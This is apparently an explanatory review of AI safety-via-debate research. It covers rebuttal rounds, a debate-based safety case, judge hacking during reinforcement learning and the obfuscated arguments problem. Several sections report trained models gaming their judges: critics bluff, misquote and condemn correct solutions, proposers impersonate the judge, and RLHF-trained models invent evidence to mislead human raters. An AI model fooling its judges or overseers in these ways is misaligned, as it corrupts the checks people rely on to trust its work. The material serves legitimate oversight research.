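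The critic's opening accounted for nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed most scores by no more than 0.02, and in the three pairs where debate had helped on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Because so few verdicts changed, it is unlikely that rebuttals helped in many debates and hurt in many others, with the effects canceling out in the average.

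Other studies of AI judges also found no clear benefit from more rounds of debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three in their 2024 experiments. In debates of up to six rounds, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, while weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. They suspect that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate continued, partly because the honest one chose its quotations badly.

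The human debates are some evidence that at least one reply is useful. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the first round. The debaters wrote their openings at the same time, so neither had yet answered the other. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic read the solution before speaking, so its opening was already a reply. The two findings are compatible if the first reply is valuable and later ones add little.

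Abolishing rebuttals on this evidence would be premature. In the wage study, stopping after the critic's first objection would prevent the defender from bringing up software and tax rules. But if the 100 records really were corrupted duplicates, it would also prevent an honest defender from explaining this, and the official would reject a sound report. None of these experiments counted the new claims introduced in each round, so they cannot show whether long debates fail because claims accumulate or because the debaters run out of useful things to say. A rebuttal round may also matter more during training, when debaters can learn from how it affects the verdict.

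### What a safety argument has to assume

To rely on debate, a developer would need more than an average improvement in accuracy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results.

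The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome, even if each does as much damage as possible.

Complexity mainly threatens the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete check of an argument, in which judges examine every claim, objection and reply. If each claim rests on three others and the argument is ten layers deep, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, claims at the bottom, too many for anyone to check. As in the prime-number debate, the debaters instead follow one path down, and the judge rules only on the claim at the end. The safety case depends on the assumption that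 the debaters choose the path well enough for this ruling to match the result of the complete check.

The judges in the experiments above worked differently, since they read the whole transcript and decided which side was right overall. Their accuracy therefore says little about whether the path would lead to the right place. For that, several things have to be true of the argument itself:

- **The debaters can find the flaw.** If the argument is obfuscated, the debate may follow a sound branch and miss the faulty step. Buhl and colleagues rely on a new set of debate rules to prevent this.
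- **Small errors do not overturn the conclusion.** The debaters will judge some sub-claims slightly wrongly, so the decomposition must not be too sensitive. Under the proposed rules, a question that fails this test gets no answer, which is safe but not useful.
- **True answers can be broken into checkable steps.** An experienced researcher may know that an experiment will fail without being able to say why. Turning that kind of knowledge into explicit steps might take an enormous argument.
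- **Words keep their meaning throughout.** A debater could shift the meaning of "unreliable" between branches of the wage argument. A judge who sees only one branch would not notice, and the proposed rules do not prevent it.

A judge's consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If a judge misreads one debate in ten at random, honest debaters still win more often than dishonest ones, and the mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds of training. But if the judge gets lost whenever an argument goes beyond three layers, every debater with a weak case has a reason to add a fourth. The persuasion experiments suggest that real judges have consistent weaknesses of this kind. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong version of the argument.

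## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts can find the judge's consistent weaknesses by trial and error over thousands of attempts. If long objections win more often than short ones, training makes long objections more common. The result is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

### How a verdict changes a debater

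In one version of the wage study, the report is sound because the 100 excluded records really were corrupted copies. A model playing the critic writes four different critiques of the report. An AI judge gives eight verdicts on each critique, and the critic's reward is the share of verdicts against the report. These figures are invented.

| Critique | Verdicts against the report | Reward | Difference from the average reward |
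|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the report is sound | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Makes one vague objection | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.06 |
| Misreads a table | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.06 |
| Lists nine doubts about the payroll data | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.31 |

Reinforcement learning makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. After this adjustment, the model is slightly more likely to list doubts about any report. The adjustment doesn't depend on why the fourth critique did well. Its length, its confident tone or one lucky phrase could have swayed the judge, and training strengthens all of them. Over thousands of reports, the features that regularly raise the reward grow stronger, while the effects of accidental ones tend to cancel out.

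Kenton and colleagues used a procedure of this kind in their 2026 experiments. They picked one turn of the debate at random, had the model write several versions of it, continued the debate from each version to a verdict, and trained the model on that turn alone.

The reward shaped the debaters' behaviour more than their instructions did. Some critics in these experiments were told to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Others were told to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both groups behaved the same way. Proposers told to give convincing wrong answers also learned to ignore this and solve the problem, probably because that was the easier way to win.

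A trick that works on the judge can also be easier to learn than the task. Models that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for true answers did much better on the problems they had trained on than on new ones. Models rewarded by an AI judge had a much smaller gap, and the difference between the two groups grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the problems. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. A critic that learns to overwhelm the judge on one report can use the same method on the next.

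### Two experiments from 2024

Models can learn to mislead people without having an opponent or being told to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. The reward for answers came from a second model that imitated human ratings. The reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests, because the people in the study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

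People then evaluated the models' work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the models were trained, but the programs were barely more correct. With one version of the reward, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers about the stories, up from 41% before training. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for, so the remaining errors took more work to find.

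Training against an opponent seemed to improve what models learned. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a lone adviser to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

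After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The two advisers, who never saw each other's arguments, became repetitive, and 98% of the material they quoted in a second speech had already appeared in the first. But replying to the other side contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading the advisers. The debaters had mainly learned to supply evidence, which helps less when the judge can already see the text. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge and draw out the debate.

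### Word limits in Google DeepMind's experiments

Kenton and colleagues let the judge read each problem in full, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The researchers trained the debater, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, it solved about 67% of held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debates, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

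Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without word limits, where long-winded critics came to win almost every debate. A proposer can't learn from debates it always loses, because correct and incorrect solutions both earn a reward close to zero. These critics were using escalating complexity to attack solutions, and they were the dishonest debaters whenever the solution was correct.

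The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning, which the judge never saw. Results were similar under all three limits, so the researchers combined them.

| How the model earned its reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
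| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on an AI judge and training on true answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note this estimate is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

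The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, while without one it fell even as the model kept earning higher rewards. Staying near the peak is valuable because a developer who does not know the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. But some of this benefit may come from debate training being slower, which puts less pressure on the judge in the same number of steps. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer.

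### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward could mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting worse at telling good from bad. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows three hypothetical judges, each given 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones.

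| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 70 | 10 | 80% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 73 | 22 | 95% | 76% | 0.19 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 1 | 21% | 44% | 0.24 |

The judge fooled by the proposer still has an accuracy of 76%, because it accepts nearly every solution and most are correct. The coefficient falls when the judge is fooled this way, and also when a critic persuades it to reject correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiments, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

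Without a critic, proposers learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and add commentary that impersonated the judge or an absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solutions must have caused this. The proposers had learned to make checking seem unnecessary instead of making their solutions too complex to check.

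When a critic was present, proposers still took shortcuts but no longer showed the other behaviours. Critics learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. They also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, which won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. In one debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

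Organising a solution into short steps did not protect the judge. When Kenton and colleagues had a lone proposer write numbered, length-limited steps, accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. They suspect the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### Rebuttals with a weaker judge

With the standard judge, letting the proposer answer the critique did not help. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and slowest when the proposer could also reply. With a reply, the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

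This suggests that rebuttals can matter more in training than they did in the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, where they changed few verdicts. The weaker judge needed the reply because critics had learned to bluff. They misquoted the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and they used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The replies were just as emphatic and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides. Critics also became more aggressive in front of the standard judge when they had 150 words.

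Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's behaviour mostly does not matter, because a developer keeps only the proposer's opening answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and say that a debate can work as intended even if the critic lies. But they still find the critics' behaviour worrying, because the word limits that control it may also rule out serious criticism. In the wage study, 150 words is enough to point out that 100 people are missing, but may be too few to explain a subtle error in a statistical correction. Another concern is that a single model plays both roles, so it learns to bluff as a critic while learning to be accurate as a proposer. The experiments did not test whether the bluffing spreads to other tasks.

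A separate experiment suggests why critics rely on such methods. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with access to the true answers. The critics learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. If honest persuasion is harder to learn than bluffing, training on verdicts will tend to produce bluffing first.

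### A critic with the last word

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found both more accurate proposers and worse judge hacking. They trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition mathematics with a weaker AI judge. During training, the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, whether or not it had found an error, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with two critic turns, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only at the end.

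The critic in this game earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and earns nothing for admitting that the solution is right. It also speaks last, so the proposer cannot answer a false accusation. In the wage study, such a critic could respond to a sound report by saying, "The agent threw out 100 low earners," and the defender would have no chance to explain that the records were copies. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before writing, whereas the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

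Proposers improved even as the judge got worse because a proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose a correct solution at first wins seven of eight verdicts and a wrong one wins three. After the critic becomes more persuasive, the correct solution wins only two and the wrong one none. The judge now usually rejects both, but the correct solution still earns more, so training continues to favour it. Progress stops only when the difference disappears, as it presumably did when DeepMind's critics had no word limit.

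The proposers' gains are hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the easier problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. The main results also come from a single random starting point for each version of the debate.

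### Selecting the arguments that win

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated training by selecting the arguments that a judge scored highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a debater drew n arguments at random from its pool and used the one with the best score, a method called best-of-n.

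If the judge ranks 50 solutions from worst (1) to best (50), the chance that this method selects the solution with rank r is

(r/50)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/50)<sup>n</sup>.

The judge's favourite therefore has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Increasing n puts more pressure on the judge without changing the model.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed this loss of accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, where selection already helped, both additions raised accuracy. On formal proofs, adding a critic raised accuracy, but adding a rebuttal lowered it. The researchers also gave proposers working alone extra space for reasoning, equal to the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better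 on the programming problems and puzzles, so its benefit there did not come just from producing more text.

Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early experiments, in which debates with critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. But those experiments were preliminary, and full training puts far more pressure on the judge than choosing the best of 10 or 20 arguments. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics might start to matter once proposers have learned to exploit ordinary ones. The study could also have missed a small effect, because its main tests used only 28 questions.

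The critiques that convinced the judge on the programming problems often included a specific counterexample. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a network with several arms and moves at random, and the program must compute the average number of steps it takes to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample answer. One critic tried small cases and concluded that the formula matched them, but still called the formula wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic said that with two arms of length one, the answer should be 4 but the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

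The study treats this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walker's first step reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The formula was wrong, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the critic's figure was wrong too. Training on such verdicts would encourage critics to give precise numbers, but not necessarily correct ones.

### Length, tone and depth

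A model can become more convincing without writing more. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics without an opponent, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. In the main experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average after training.

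Google's Gemma models showed the opposite pattern. Three of five training runs produced judge hacking, and in those three the share of answers cut off for length rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the other two runs, it stayed at 23% or below. A word limit would therefore block only one way of fooling the judge.

The 20% accuracy was deliberately low, because Zhou had prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by

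(1 − a)f − am.

The overstatement can never exceed 1 − a, because the judge can only overrate answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the limit was 80 percentage points, and the actual overstatement was about 74. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the overstatement was about 9 points. Judge hacking can therefore cause the largest overstatement on hard problems, where developers also most need help with supervision.

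Using several judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to approve an answer, still accepted 55% of one trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou trained a model against the panel itself, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's did help. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution but did not have to commit to an answer first. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own. On programming tasks, the same rule made a small judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The official in the wage study, who cannot redo the analysis, would be in a similar position.

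Most of this evidence concerns length, tone and plausibility. None of these studies measured whether training makes arguments deeper, with each claim resting on another that the judge must also check. Debaters had few chances to build such arguments, since DeepMind's longest debates had only a solution, a critique and one reply. To detect growth in depth, researchers would need to run longer debates at several points in training and count the claims still unresolved after each round. A limit on words per turn might not prevent this growth. In the three-round wage debate, each of the defender's replies made three new claims. At 25 words per claim, each reply would take 75 words, half of DeepMind's highest limit.

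## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the wage debates so far, the critic of a false report knew the flaw was that the agent had dropped 100 people who were out of work. Suppose instead that the agent's analysis has 1,000 steps, and an error in one of them creates the whole wage gain. Both debaters have seen thousands of similar studies and are confident that the programme did not raise wages, but neither knows which step is wrong. When the official asks the critic to point to the error, the critic can only say that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being the faulty one.

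Barnes and Christiano described this situation in 2020 and named it the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three other things are true of the argument:

- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
- It is so large that a simple search, such as checking steps at random, is unlikely to find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

The official cannot just side with the critic, because a dishonest critic can give the same reply to a sound report.

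| | Obfuscated argument | Sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| What the defender says | Every step is very probably right | The same |
| What the critic says | At least one step is wrong, but I don't know which | The same |
| Checking one of 1,000 steps at random | The step passes 99.9% of the time | The step always passes |

A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error will accept obfuscated ones. The judge can avoid that mistake by rejecting every argument that might hide an error, but will then reject many sound arguments too. Barnes made this point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), describing the difficulty as accepting long honest arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones.

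The critic's failure to name an error would be good evidence if the official knew that the critic would have found a real one. Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and the critic finds a flaw that exists with probability d and never invents one. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

For d = 90%, that is 9%. For d = 1%, it is 49.7%, so the official learns almost nothing from the critic's failure. An honest defender would therefore like to prove that d is high. Barnes and Christiano's problem arises when the defender can't do this because d is low, the defender doesn't know d, or the defender knows it only from experience that a debate cannot convey.

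### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two prime numbers, both so large that finding them is impractical. However, quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs one of the quick tests, which reports that the number is not prime. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

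1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but could not reliably tell which without being able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its two claims must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which.

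Taken literally, the example has a gap. The larger of the two factors is above the number's square root and the smaller is below it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. The gap closes if the dishonest debater instead claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. A number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime, so the two claims together still support the dishonest answer, and exactly one is false because only the smaller factor is in that range.

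A critic who could always tell which branch was false would find the factor after about 1,000 splits, just as the critic in the prime-counting debate narrows the range to a single number. If the critic has to guess, the chance of staying on the false branch is 1/2 at each split and 1 in 1,024 after ten splits. After even one wrong guess, the debate ends at a claim where the dishonest debater is right.

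*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. This takes almost no effort, but the critic has to search every interval.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The critic's failure to find a mistake would then count in favour of the proof, while nobody would expect the honest debater to produce the factors. Judges could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a computation known to be very hard. Barnes and Christiano think realistic cases are harder to recognise, and note that mathematicians have believed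 some incorrect proofs for years.

### Argument trees from the physics debates

The realistic cases came from debates on physics problems. The debaters knew physics, and the judges, recruited online, knew little of it. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Barnes and Christiano present obfuscated arguments for wrong answers to three of the problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The dishonest answers on one level are supposed to imply the dishonest answer on the level above. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two questions is supposed to show that something speeds up. The flaw is either a place where this implication fails or a dishonest answer that is obviously worse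 than the honest one.

Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw short of reading every node. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. The dishonest debater builds such a tree from many plausible sub-claims whose truth neither debater can judge, so each one is only slightly suspect. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had studied.

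One reader of the post noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had assigned each part of the argument the same probability of being wrong, which is what someone who knew no physics would have done after hearing that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and one of the researchers replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

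The honest trees were large too. Two had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree expanded. In the tree for the "Three bergs" problem, more than 20 nodes had led to only one point simple enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of the other nodes. The debater would then have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

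Even at the ends of the branches, the debaters barely disagreed. The largest gap was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. The reason lies in how the team scored probabilities, which was by how closely they matched the judge's own. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 99.99% likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a judge who gives the claim probability p favours the honest debater only if

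p × ln(0.9999 / 0.96) + (1 − p) × ln(0.0001 / 0.04) > 0,

which requires p to be above 99.3%. A judge who is 98% sure that the claim is true would therefore rule for the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano call the required confidence "probably unreasonable," and a layperson reading about buoyancy has little basis for telling 98% from 99.5%.

The team also found examples of this tactic in free-form debates, but its advantage there was less clear because dishonest debaters could already evade questions and shift the meaning of words.

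### What limited debaters can prove

In theory, debate seemed able to do much more. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them, four of which matter here. Barnes and Christiano's team had extended Irving and colleagues' result for the class PSPACE to the class NEXP by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.

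| Class | Which problems it contains | Matching form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient judge can check | One adviser and no opponent |
| MA | The same, but the judge may use random checks and accept a small chance of error | Debate when the debaters have limited computing power |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate between unlimited debaters |
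| NEXP | Every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long | Debate with cross-examination between unlimited debaters |

"Exponentially long" means the length can double with each symbol added to the question. For a question 100 symbols long, the proof might have 2<sup>100</sup> steps, too many for anyone to write down. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited powers, writes one proof of reasonable length, and Arthur, who has little time, checks it using coin flips.

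The PSPACE and NEXP results require debaters with unlimited computation, which researchers never expected to build. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI models would have internal shortcuts for finding the flawed branch, so they could guide a judge through small parts of an argument too large to write out. They later decided this was too optimistic. They conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Roughly, this means the whole argument must be short enough for a debater to write out and search for errors.

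*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how debate loses its efficiency when the critic cannot locate the flaw. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a human, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate with two levels, the proposer writes out its own 1,000 steps, the critic identifies the incorrect one, and the proposer expands only that step, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the critic does not know which of the first 1,000 steps is incorrect, it has to examine the expansion of every one, which again takes a million steps.

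Debate would still have some use if it were limited to MA. An AI critic might read a million steps overnight and direct a human judge to the one that is wrong. One commenter on the 2020 post suggested a similar format, in which both debaters write out their full arguments and then quote the weak passages in each other's. One of the researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they would run debate in practice. The format would not work for arguments too long to write down.

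A long argument can also be trustworthy if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless the argument contains many flaws. If the conclusion were false, a few random checks would probably find a flaw. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small enough or robust enough.

Knowledge that comes from experience is an especially hard case. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the critic could challenge whichever figure was wrong. The debate would then continue as in the prime-counting example. But a model has no record of how a rule performed on each piece of data, so neither side could say which half to examine.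 Similarly, the debaters in the wage example learned from thousands of earlier studies that the programme did not work, but they cannot take the official through those studies one by one.

Later work treats the problem as unsolved or only partly solved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists obfuscated arguments among the difficulties that remain even with cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues call them the main way a debate could fail to match a complete check of the argument, though they are optimistic about a newer protocol, described in a later section.

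### Whether such arguments look suspicious

If obfuscated arguments had a recognisable form, judges could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs. One is that the argument does not reflect the debater's real reasons for its belief, but this can also happen when an honest expert has to justify an intuition to a layperson. The other is that the argument is long and depends on many claims all being true, which was also the case for the honest argument trees about physics.

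An expert may still sense that something is wrong with an argument. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look "a bit fishy," because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics, and a judge who knows less than the debaters is always in that position.

The honest debater could try to explain why they suspect the argument is flawed. A commenter on the 2020 post proposed letting the debaters argue about whether an argument was obfuscated, and one of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. The worry was that an expert might only be able to say that, after solving many physics problems, this approach feels messy and another clean. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have no way to compare their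 instincts.

It may be more promising to test whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. People who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in a primality proof is right, but nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes named a protocol that separates these two kinds of case as one of two main hopes for dealing with the problem. With such a protocol, the judge would know whether d in the earlier formula is high or low. Judges could then trust some long and fragile arguments, but the protocol would not help when no human-readable argument exists for something a model has learned.

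### Whether a stronger critic would find the flaw

More computing power sometimes helps the critic. A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak forms of the problem are common whenever someone asks for the best of something. A debater can present the best answer it has found while knowing that further work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing power could find it and win. A developer could therefore run the debate twice, giving each side the extra computing power in turn, and see whether the verdict changes.

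Partial effort does not help in this way with factoring, because a debater has nothing to show the judge until it finds a factor. The same is true of searching for one bad step in an argument. If the argument has a million steps and the critic can examine 10,000, the critic has a 1% chance of finding a single flaw. Ten times the computing power raises this to 10%. But in self-play the dishonest debater improves whenever the critic does, and it could use the same extra power to make the argument ten times longer, which would bring the chance back down to 1%.

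The developer also cannot give more power to only the honest side, because it does not know in advance which side is honest. Unequal debaters can create a different problem, where the stronger one knows where the flaw is and hides it. When asked about this case under the 2025 post, Irving replied that debate depends on the critic knowing what the proposer knows. Using similar models for both roles and letting the critic see the proposer's context or internal reasoning should make it hard to hide a known flaw. Neither measure helps when the proposer does not know where the flaw is.

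### Whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments

The evidence from 2020 is thinner than some later descriptions suggest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and that debaters will probably tend towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious in the interview with Filan, saying that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people, but was pessimistic and believed the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

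By 2025, Barnes saw several reasons the problem might be rare. The general method for constructing obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used the wrong tactics instead of building sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. Another commenter, on the 2024 post, doubted that a liar could keep a large invented argument from contradicting itself. These are conjectures too, and Barnes thought it easy to find at least some questions that have no compact and sturdy honest argument. One example is how to translate a language that a model has learned only from untranslated text, because the model's knowledge rests on patterns across the whole body of text.

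An AI system could also produce an obfuscated argument without planning to. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer is unlikely to know where they are. If an AI agent writes such a function and has to defend it in a debate, the agent and the critic may both suspect that the code is wrong but be unable to find the error. The agent in the wage study could easily produce an analysis with the same problem.

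No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have tested whether language models produce obfuscated arguments in debate, or whether honest models lose to them. In the closest experiment, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. One model broke a claim into sub-claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. Obfuscated arguments motivated this design, but Guan and Hou state that they did not build a test with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They also kept the argument trees shallow to save computing power.

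The models did not learn the game well. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the second model's estimates stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. With the smallest model, these estimates were about 60% accurate throughout training. Incoherent arguments are different from obfuscated ones, so this failure is no evidence of how common obfuscated arguments are.

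Other recent experiments used debates too short for the problem to appear fully. Arcadia Alignment, whose debates ended after one rebuttal, lists splitting problems into sub-claims as future work. To save money, the researchers turned off the critic's private reasoning, so it had to look for flaws in front of the judge. It often announced several errors and withdrew each one before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Those flaws could be found, but a critic facing an obfuscated argument might raise only false alarms.

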